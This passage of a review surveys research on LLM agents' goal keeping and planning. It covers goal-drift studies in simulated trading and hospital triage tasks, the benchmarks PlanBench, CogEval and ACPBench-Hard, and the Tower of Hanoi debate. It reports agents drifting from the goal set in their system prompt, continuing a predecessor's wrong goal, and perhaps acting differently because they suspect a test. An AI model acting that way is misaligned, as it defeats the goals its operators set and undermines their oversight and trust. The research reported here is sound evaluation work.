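| Model | Drift after the temporary goal | Goal stated at the end, with added pressure |
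|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No action drift in 240 runs; slight inaction drift in the hardest conditions | Never the wrong goal |
| GPT-4o | Substantial | Sometimes the wrong goal |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Almost no action drift without pressure, but growing inaction drift | The wrong goal more often than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | Substantial after only 16 steps, even without pressure | The wrong goal in most runs |

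Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase in all four models. Sonnet's record is still impressive, because its longest temporary phase lasted 64 steps and filled more than 90,000 tokens of context. Inaction drift was consistently larger than action drift, so agents were more likely to fail to sell the wrong shares than to buy more of them.

The goals that agents stated at the end largely matched their behaviour, so most of the drift in GPT-4o mini looks more like goal replacement than goal neglect. However, an agent asked to explain itself could also be inferring its goal from what it has just done. Another model categorised the stated goals, which adds some uncertainty.

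These models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the same test to compare later models because it was already too easy for Sonnet. Choosing between two opposite goals is also much simpler than most real work, or than Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated business over a far longer period.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two with and without a reasoning trace ("thinking"). The goal was profit, and the prompt was even more explicit than Arike's firm version. After 30 steps under pressure, all the newer models still followed the goal apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted as before.

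The researchers then gave each newer model the full record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten more steps with the original goal still in the system prompt. Such a handover could easily happen in practice, for example when a company upgrades its model halfway through a job or a cheaper agent hands work to a better one.

Menon and colleagues changed the drift score so that an agent could recover from an earlier mistake:

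drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) ÷ total budget

An agent scores 0 if it holds only the right shares, 1 if it holds only the wrong ones, and 0.5 if it splits its holdings evenly between the two. Under Arike's cumulative action score, a bad first quarter would still count however well the agent did afterwards.

Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift in GPT-4o mini's run and usually increased it. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude generally identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. All the models inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so the result might be different with another history. Most models also varied considerably from one attempt to the next.

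#### After a temporary goal

A harder version combined the handover with a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini first pursued lower emissions for 32 steps and should then have switched to profit. Ten steps after that point, the new model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all drift within its ten steps. When the temporary phase lasted only 16 steps, the thinking version of Gemini did so too.

Most of the others identified profit as the new goal. They put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the environmental shares they had inherited. This is informative as a test of prospective memory because the models evidently detected that it was time to switch but still carried out only part of the instruction. It is also the closest of these results to goal neglect.

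However, the wording of the prompt explains some of the failures. Menon and colleagues compared prompts stating that the budget included shares the agent already held with prompts that left this out. In the handover under pressure, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when the prompt included the statement. Without it, the model may have interpreted the goal correctly but misinterpreted what it was supposed to do with the old shares. The other models' behavior changed little between prompts, so ambiguity is probably not the main cause of their drift.

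A test designed for prospective memory would need a few more controls. When the cue appeared, the experimenter could remind some agents of the instruction and tell others only that the condition had been met. If only the reminder helped, the agents had probably lost track of their intention. If the announcement was enough, they had probably failed to check for the cue. An agent that still kept the old shares after both messages would have trouble acting on the instruction.

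#### Does obeying the system prompt predict resistance?

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over user messages. One might expect a model that does this reliably to resist drift. Menon and colleagues tested this by putting the profit goal in the system prompt and then instructing the agent, in a user message, to minimise emissions instead. They applied no other pressure and gave each model ten runs of ten steps.

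They also reversed the agent's goal partway through. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. They didn't tell the agent about the change, but the new goal appeared at the start of its context, above a record of its own profit-seeking.

| Model | Removes all drift after a 32-step temporary goal | Adopts the reversed goal | Follows the system prompt over the user |
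|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | In every run |
| GPT-5-mini | No | Yes | In every run |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | More than any other model outside the GPT family |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | Mostly | More often than the non-thinking version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, non-thinking | No | No | Rarely |

How well a model followed the hierarchy was a poor predictor of its results on the other tests. Qwen did comparatively well on the direct test of hierarchy-following but drifted in several of the others, while Gemini usually obeyed the user but easily adopted the reversed goal. The sample is too small to measure a correlation precisely, but these exceptions show that the direct test cannot replace the others.

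The two situations differ because an agent that inherits a drifted portfolio has not been asked to do something else. A user who openly asks for something else may have changed their mind, so an agent that complies could be trying to help. Menon and colleagues also suggest that some models may have detected that they were in a test and followed the latest instruction to show that they were adaptable.

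#### A hospital version

Menon and colleagues also built a task in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency department. Its goal is to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths push it to put the sickest first. The drift score is the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent makes.

Inherited drift was much weaker here. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen still showed notable drift, and after a temporary goal, only Qwen and the non-thinking Gemini failed to recover fully. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and the agent can correct its predecessor's mistakes by writing a new order. The models' values may also have mattered, since an agent that "drifts" in this task is giving priority to people who may be dying. Five runs per condition are too few to tell which of these factors made the difference,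 but the results show that a model's resistance to drift in one job may not carry over to another.

### Unable, or not using the ability?

An agent that knows its goal may fail to reach it because it lacks the skill. Menon's models had recovered fully in other conditions, which suggests that they had the skill but did not always use it. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, where they define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards its given goal.

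They first test a model on separate subtasks, then use the results to estimate how well it should do on a larger task if it made full use of its abilities. They compare this estimate with its actual performance. Suppose a model can measure a block accurately when that is its only task, by averaging several readings. If it takes only one reading when it has to choose the tallest blocks for a tower, the tower may be too short because the model did not use an ability it had. A model that could not measure blocks accurately would build an equally short tower without being any less goal-directed.

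Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its overall performance. Prompts meant to motivate the model helped only moderately. The method assumes that the subtasks used to measure ability cover every skill the larger task needs. If they leave out the skill of combining the steps, a model that lacks it will appear less goal-directed than it is.

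### A weakened goal or a copied pattern?

Drift could happen because the goal loses influence as the context fills up, or because models tend to continue patterns in their context. In the second case, a long record of buying the wrong shares would make another such purchase more likely. Longer runs produce more drift, but this is consistent with both explanations, because a longer run moves the goal further back and also adds more examples to copy.

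Arike and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the goal's distance from the effect of the agent's earlier behaviour. In one experiment, they replaced the whole temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This kept the goal equally far back but removed the examples of the agent pursuing profit. Every model drifted much less than in the original test, except on Haiku's inaction score, so distance alone explains rather little of the drift.

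In another experiment, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random text. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. This is weaker evidence for copying than it appears, because an agent that imitates random text can't use its tools and so receives the maximum drift score without pursuing any rival goal. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

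They also had Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's temporary phase than after its own, and Sonnet showed action drift for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Arike and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's record contained helpful reminders of the main goal. But the swap changes both the reminders and the pattern of behaviour. The two models also still differed greatly, whichever record they continued.

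Menon's goal reversal is stronger evidence that models copy their earlier actions. Qwen and the non-thinking Claude had followed a profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, so they could keep to a system prompt from at least that far back. Yet after only 15 steps of their own profit-seeking, they failed to take up a new goal placed in the system prompt. Their earlier actions now conflicted with the goal. The comparison is imperfect because the new goal was lower emissions and the messages now pushed towards profit, a combination these models might have found harder from the start.

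On this evidence, copying earlier behaviour explains drift after a change of goal or a handover better than the goal fading with distance does. Firmer wording in the prompt still helps, so the outcome probably depends on how clearly the goal is stated compared with how much contrary behaviour the context contains. Drift is therefore partly a problem of inhibitory control, because the agent's own history creates the prepotent response, as a run of PRESS answers does in a go/no-go test.

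Neither study rules out the possibility that an agent taking over a drifted run might keep the wrong shares simply because selling them takes extra steps. The agent inherits both the shares and a record of how they were bought. To separate the two effects, researchers could give a new agent the same portfolio with a short, neutral history. If it sold the shares promptly, the record would be the cause, and a harness could reduce the drift by summarising or removing old actions. If it kept them, clearing the history would not help, and the agent would need a more explicit instruction to sell.

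## Finding a plan that reaches the goal

An agent that keeps track of its goal still has to work out which steps will reach it and in what order. Researchers usually test this with small artificial problems because a program can then check every step of the answer.

### What a planning problem contains

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one that meets the goal.

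The standard example is Blocksworld, in which blocks stand on a table or on one another. A simple version has one kind of action, moving a block to the table or onto another block. The action's preconditions are that nothing is on top of the block being moved or, if it is going onto another block, on top of that block. Its effects are that the block is in its new place and any block that was directly under it now has nothing on top.

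Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to put A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move C to the table | Nothing on C | A, B and C on the table |
| 2 | Move B onto C | Nothing on B or C | B on C; A and C on the table |
| 3 | Move A onto B | Nothing on A or B | A on B, B on C, C on the table |

A checking program starts from the initial state and works through the plan one action at a time, testing each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. If a precondition fails, the program rejects the plan at that step. If all the preconditions hold, it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

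The same three moves fail in a different order. Someone eager to put A on B might do so at step 2, but the checker would then reject the plan at step 3, because B cannot move onto C with A on top of it. The checker needs no answer key because it accepts any sequence that works, but it cannot show whether a shorter plan exists.

### The Tower of London

The Tower of London is a planning problem of this kind. Its three pegs can hold up to one, two and three beads, and the player moves one bead at a time to match a goal arrangement in as few moves as possible. Psychologists vary the difficulty mainly by changing how many moves the shortest solution needs.

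*Analiza kognitivnih zmogljivosti LLM* (Žužek, 2025) tested five language models on a text version of the Tower of London in April 2025. In one five-move problem, the tallest peg holds a red bead on top of a green one, the middle peg holds a blue bead and the shortest peg is empty. The goal is to have all three on the tallest peg, with blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. One solution is to move red to the shortest peg and green onto blue, then move red, green and blue in turn to the tallest peg.

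Moving blue to the tallest peg first looks right because it puts blue where it belongs, but red and green are underneath in the wrong order, so blue has to come off again. This adds at least two moves. The students in Miyake's study made many of their Tower of Hanoi mistakes at points like this.

Each model made 21 attempts across seven problems, which needed two to seven moves. Grok 3 found a shortest solution 17 times, DeepSeek V3 14 times, Qwen 235B-A22B 13 times, Gemini 2.0 Flash 9 times and Mistral 12B 7 times. None solved the seven-move problem, though one problem is weak evidence of a limit. Žužek counted a solution with any extra moves as a failure, so some rejected answers may still have reached the goal. Žužek acknowledges that newer models have made the results partly outdated.

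The number of moves is also an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is. In *No Plan, Yet Human*, Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 24 standard problems people find hardest, using existing results from 155 healthy people and 140 patients with Parkinson's disease, mild cognitive impairment or stroke. The minimum number of moves gave worse predictions than either a search program that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet, or a robot controller that never looks ahead. At each step, the controller picks the move that most directly reduces the distance to the goal, which can include clearing something out of the way.

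The search program predicted healthy people's difficulties at least as well as the controller did. The controller predicted the patient groups' difficulties better, most clearly for people with Parkinson's disease, though its advantage was not statistically reliable for people with mild cognitive impairment. Migacev and colleagues infer that people rely more on reacting to the current position as their ability to plan declines. The same controller can solve long Blocksworld problems in close to the fewest possible moves without looking ahead, so a good solution from a language model doesn't prove that the model looked ahead.

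### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

At first, language models were very poor at even small planning problems. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built the *PlanBench* tests (2022), which consist mainly of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The shortest plan for each problem has 2 to 16 steps. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved no problems with five blocks.

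A model that solves a Blocksworld problem might be relying on familiar words, since its training text contains many descriptions of stacking things. PlanBench therefore has a "mystery" version, which keeps the structure of each problem but changes the names. In the three-block problem, for example, "move" could become "feast" and "on top of" could become "craves". A conventional planning program would solve the renamed version just as easily, because it uses only each action's preconditions and effects.

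Models before late 2024 solved at most a few per cent of the mystery problems. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write a long reasoning trace, solved 52.8 per cent of them and 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems. When the names were randomly generated, it solved 37.3 per cent, while earlier models had solved none. Its accuracy on the ordinary version fell quickly when the researchers gave it 110 harder problems.

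The drop from 97.8 to 52.8 per cent shows that o1-preview depended partly on the words, but not necessarily that it was repeating memorised solutions. Ordinary names also make the rules easier to follow, and a person would probably make more mistakes too if the rules used words like "feast" and "crave".

### Planning from a cognitive map

Another psychological test of planning comes from experiments on how animals and people find their way. Rats that had explored a maze without any reward could quickly find a short route to food placed there later. This suggested that they had learned a cognitive map, a representation of how places connect that they could use to reach new goals.

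*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adapted human experiments to test eight language models, including GPT-4. The original experiments used pictures or videos, so the models were unlikely to have seen the text versions in training. One prompt describes a lobby with two doors. The first leads through rooms 1 and 3 to room 5, which contains $10, and the second leads through rooms 2 and 4 to room 6, which contains $50. The model should choose room 2.

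The researchers then change part of the environment. If room 5 now contains $100, the model should switch to room 1. It should also switch if the rewards stay the same but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. In both cases, the model has to combine the new fact with the rest of the map, so remembering that room 2 was the right answer does not help. Other prompts replace the rooms with people or objects, and the underlying maps range from simple lines to dense clusters.

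GPT-4 did well when it had to take one step, with an average score of .99 out of 1. Its score fell to .82 for two steps and .55 for three. On the maps with dense clusters, Momennejad and colleagues found three main kinds of failure:

- The model invented a connection between two rooms. This happened in more than 20 per cent of GPT-4's four-step plans.
- It gave a longer route when the prompt asked for the shortest.
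- It went round in a loop.

When the researchers asked only which rooms were connected, the models answered well. They had the information but did not use it reliably to plan. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that the models did not understand the map as a whole. The results don't show how people would have done on the same prompts, since nobody took the text versions.

#### The modular planner

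Another explanation is that a model can do each part of planning but can't coordinate the parts. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, tried to supply that coordination with a harness that divides planning among six modules. The modules roughly match functions that neuroscientists associate with particular brain regions. Each module is a separate call to a language model with its own instructions and a few examples.

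On the three-block problem, the system might work as follows. The Task Decomposer sets an intermediate goal of getting C onto the table. The Actor proposes moving A onto B, but the Monitor rejects this because C is on top of A, and sends the Actor the reason. The Actor then proposes two legal moves, C to the table and B onto C. The Predictor works out the state each would produce, and the Evaluator estimates how many steps would then remain to the intermediate goal. Moving C to the table leaves none, so the system chooses that move. The Orchestrator confirms that the intermediate goal is complete, and the process repeats for the final goal.

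With GPT-4 in every module, the system solved all the problems that required finding the best route to the larger of two rewards, and it never used an invented connection. It also beat the other methods on the mystery problems in PlanBench and solved nearly seven times as many three-disk Tower of Hanoi problems as GPT-4 alone. It was no better than the other prompting methods at adapting to changed rewards.

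Calling the model more often does not fully explain the improvement, because several copies of GPT-4 debating the answer did worse, and so did a system that searched through possible plans without the other modules. Telling GPT-4 a good strategy for the Tower of Hanoi helped, but not as much. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the final version of the study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, attributes the models' difficulties to trouble coordinating functions that they can often carry out separately. The system makes many model calls, and on PlanBench the researchers had to leave out the search through possible moves because it needed too many.

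### Can language models plan unaided?

The Monitor in this system is itself a language model, and Kambhampati and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that language models cannot plan or check plans on their own, though they can help with planning. On their view, a model produces text that resembles the plans in its training data. That text can look right at every step and still break a rule, and a model that judges plans by the same resemblance may miss the error.

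LLM-Modulo is a proposed division of labour in which a language model suggests a plan, an ordinary program checks it, and the model tries again using the program's error messages. The program guarantees that the plan works. The early PlanBench results fit this proposal well, particularly the near-total failure on renamed problems.

The modular planner is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since its Monitor stopped every illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi tests, but these were small puzzles with few rules. o1 was a bigger challenge. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Kambhampati's group treated it as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model". The distinction is reasonable because o1 was trained differently from earlier models and works differently. But it also narrows the original claim considerably, since most leading models now reason in writing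 before they answer.

#### Frontier models against specialised planners

The strongest evidence that such models can plan unaided comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which was revised in 2026 to include newer models. It uses 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, transport and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some were far larger than anything in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

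The models received each problem in PDDL, a formal language that specifies the objects, actions, initial state and goal, and could not use any tools. The researchers compared them with three classical planners, which are programs that search for a plan. These were LAMA, a common baseline in such studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. A program called VAL checked every plan from the models, and any plan that worked counted as a success, however long it was.

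| Planner or model | Ordinary names: solved out of 360 | Random names: solved out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than any of the planners, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. The claim that language models cannot find valid plans without help is therefore no longer true of the best ones. The comparison includes no frontier models from late 2026, but the improvement from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro gives no reason to expect them to do worse.

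Random names still lowered every successful model's score, though Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems. In its reasoning traces, it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, so it may have drawn on what it had learned about them in training. In the other four domains, which it never recognised, it solved 141 problems with ordinary names and only seven fewer with random names, so familiarity with the domain can't explain most of that success.

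The results vary a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner and 44 in Childsnack, while the best planner solved 38 and 31. In both domains, the same pattern of actions repeats many times. In Rovers, Gemini solved only 16 problems, while the planner LAMA solved 34.

Counting any valid plan as a success also favours a simple method. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from scratch. This gives the shortest plan in the three-block example, but it can add many unnecessary moves when parts of the goal are already in place. Žužek would have marked a plan with unnecessary moves as a failure. The comparison is strong evidence that models can find plans that work, but it did not test whether they can find the shortest ones.

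The evidence also supports Kambhampati's practical advice better than the claim about ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, so anyone who relies on its plans would still want a checker. A classical planner runs on one processor core and often finishes in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-card memory. However, somebody must first describe the problem to the planner in a formal language such as PDDL, and users rarely give an agent instructions in that form.

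### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts of planning a model is good at, which a count of solved problems does not show. It uses ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions split evenly across eight planning subtasks. The model has to produce its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

| Subtask | What the model has to do |
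|---|---|
| Applicability | List every action that is possible now |
| Progression | State what an action would change |
| Validation | Find the first step in a plan that fails |
| Justification | Remove unnecessary steps from a plan |
| Next action | Choose an action that leads towards the goal |
| Reachability | Work out which facts could ever become true |
| Action reachability | Find an action that can never become possible |
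| Landmarks | Find a fact that must become true in every successful plan |

In the three-block problem, for instance, "C is on the table" is a landmark. Every plan that builds the tower must put C there at some point, although the goal does not mention the table.

Huang and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Most models answered in three ways: directly, with a reasoning trace, and in an agent harness where they could keep files of notes on the states they had examined.

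#### How the statistical model works

The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. They compared versions with one to four abilities, and the best balance of accuracy and simplicity came from a version with two:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

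Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so a model needs both abilities to answer correctly. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of meeting a question's demand on the first ability and a 0.3 chance of meeting its demand on the second. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Raising the first probability to 1 would increase this only to 0.30, while doubling the second would increase it to 0.54.

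The researchers also tried a formula that adds the abilities together before converting them into a probability, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. With the same gaps between ability and difficulty as in the example, it would give a probability of about 0.79 instead of 0.27. It fitted the data hardly better than a formula with a single ability.

The evidence for two abilities is good but not overwhelming. When Huang and colleagues held back some of the answers, the two-ability model predicted 86.1 per cent of them correctly and the single-ability model 84.7 per cent. They also acknowledge that the two groups may result partly from how the benchmark divides planning into subtasks.

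#### What improves with size and reasoning

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It involves judging whether an action is possible and what it would change, and it matters most for applicability, progression and validation. The second, structural enumeration, involves working out what is reachable across the whole range of possible states. It matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks.

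Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration. In a regression across all the models, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was +4.34 for operational reasoning and +0.07 for structural enumeration. Using reasoning traces was associated with an increase of 1.81 in operational reasoning and a decrease of 0.39 in structural enumeration. The harness with files showed the same pattern, with an increase of 1.97 and a decrease of 1.19.

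In one question about moving packages by truck and aeroplane, the model had to find an action that could never become possible, such as unloading the aeroplane at a place with no airport. It instead chose a flight between two airports, which was possible from the start. Its notes contained the correct rule that both ends of a flight must be airports, but the model had wrongly inferred which places were airports from where the aeroplane was.

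Tests that supply the possible answers miss much of this weakness. On action reachability, the models were right 63 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, but less than 3 per cent of the time when they had to find an impossible action themselves. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on the yes-or-no questions. But the models also scored 69 per cent with four options, where guessing would give only 25 per cent, so they could often recognise an impossible action even though they could rarely find one.

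#### Why the second ability lags

Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B different kinds of help. In one condition, a program gave the model a list of everything reachable. In another, the model had to write its own program to produce the list. In a third, it reviewed its failures and tried again.

| Subtask | Reasoning trace alone | Reachable items supplied | Own program | Review of failures |
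|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

They conclude that the model can read such a list but cannot produce one. The reachability results support this. A correct list raised accuracy by 13 points, and the model's own programs usually failed because they described the problem wrongly. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a misleading list lowered accuracy sharply, so the list's content must have mattered.

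The other two subtasks support the conclusion less well. A list of reachable facts does not directly identify landmarks, so it is understandable that the list did not improve results there. But the list for action reachability included the possible actions, and the model still found an impossible one only 10 per cent of the time. Reviewing its failures also helped the model more with landmarks than the list did. The second ability therefore responds more to a better harness than the regression suggests.

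Very low scores also make improvement hard to detect. On the quarter of questions hardest for the second ability, Qwen3.5-27B got only 1 per cent right in the file-keeping harness. It might have become somewhat better at working out what is reachable without getting many more of these answers completely right.

The main limitation is the size of the models. Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or any other leading proprietary model, and they accept that the second ability might emerge in larger models or with different training. Corrêa's Sokoban results are only weak evidence about whether leading models have it. Sokoban depends heavily on judging what is still reachable, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, but none of the three planners solved more than 22, so the problems may simply have been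 hard.

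## Carrying out a long plan without error

In Corrêa's tests, models wrote some plans with more than 1,000 steps, and a single wrong step can make such a plan useless. Carrying out hundreds of steps without error is a different ability from working out what to do, and researchers have mostly studied it with the Tower of Hanoi.

The puzzle starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move shifts the top disk of one peg to another peg, and a disk can never rest on a smaller one.

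### Why the puzzle tests execution

Before the largest of *n* disks can move, the player has to shift the *n* − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. The largest disk then takes one move, and the other disks have to move again to go on top of it. The minimum number of moves, M, is therefore:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1 moves. One disk needs 1 move, three need 7, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

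The same reasoning gives the recursive method, which is to move the smaller stack out of the way, move the largest disk, then move the smaller stack onto it. Someone who knows this method has almost no searching left to do. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses an even simpler rule, in which the position of the rightmost 1 in the binary form of the move number gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't make any move harder to choose.

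The students in Miyake's study mostly did not use this method, so their scores depended on resisting moves that looked right but were wrong. A language model has probably been trained on many explanations of the puzzle and programs that solve it, so a tall tower mainly tests whether the model can keep track of the disks and apply a known rule repeatedly.

The first trials used towers too small to test whether a model could carry out a long plan without error. In *Artificial Neuropsychology*, Vazquez (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three disks, and both found the seven-move solution, which they could have memorised. Vazquez also disguised the puzzle as a crane moving filter platforms between holes, and changed a rule so that a platform could rest on another that was half its weight. This version takes only five moves, because the middle platform can sit on the smallest while the largest moves.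 On a scale where 1 is the best possible solution, five programmers averaged .94 and GPT-4 averaged .61. GPT-4 scored zero when given a hint that this was not the Tower of Hanoi.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The puzzle became the centre of a public argument when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once puzzles pass a certain size. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure, but a solution did not have to be the shortest.

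| Puzzle | What the model has to do | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move the stack to the third peg | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker jumping | Swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping forwards | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
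| Blocks World | Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one | By 30 blocks |

The number of moves alone did not determine how hard a puzzle was. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move river crossing. The models also wrote shorter reasoning traces as they approached the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

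Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They take this as evidence that the models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps. The same result would also occur if the models already knew the method and had trouble executing it from the start, because the prompt would then add nothing.

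They found the same with checker jumping, which they added because its solution is less well known. But the procedure they supplied is a search, in which the model tries moves and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so this result is weak evidence about execution.

### Which objections survive

#### Output limits

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that long solutions exceed the models' token limits. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes 82,000, while Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000. The objection is sound for the tallest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12 disks.

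The output limit does not explain the collapse at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which Lawsen concedes comes well before models reach that limit. Lawsen suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found errors in the lists. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 needed for ten.

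*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

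#### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen also pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The original study had counted failures on these impossible puzzles against the models. The objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now consider only smaller groups. They reply that the models had already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

Not all reasoning models of the time failed in this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably took 100 pairs across. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but the solution can repeat one safe routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three,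 where very few sequences of crossings work.

#### Answers written as programs

Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably common in training data, and say they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

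A correct program shows that the model can produce the method, at least from memory, but a computer then carries out the 32,767 moves. The same distinction applies to models that run code to pass the Stroop test. An agent with a code tool should write the program, but its success would not show how well it would handle a long task that no short program can do.

These replies do not refute the finding that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi long before they ran out of space. But those mistakes do not show that the models lack general reasoning ability, because even a very low error rate can ruin a long solution.

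### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and can never correct a mistake. It completes two steps with probability p × p, and *n* steps with probability:

P(success) = pⁿ

To find how long a task it completes at a success rate *s*, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so:

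n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed at a 50% success rate | Chance of solving ten disks (1,023 moves) |
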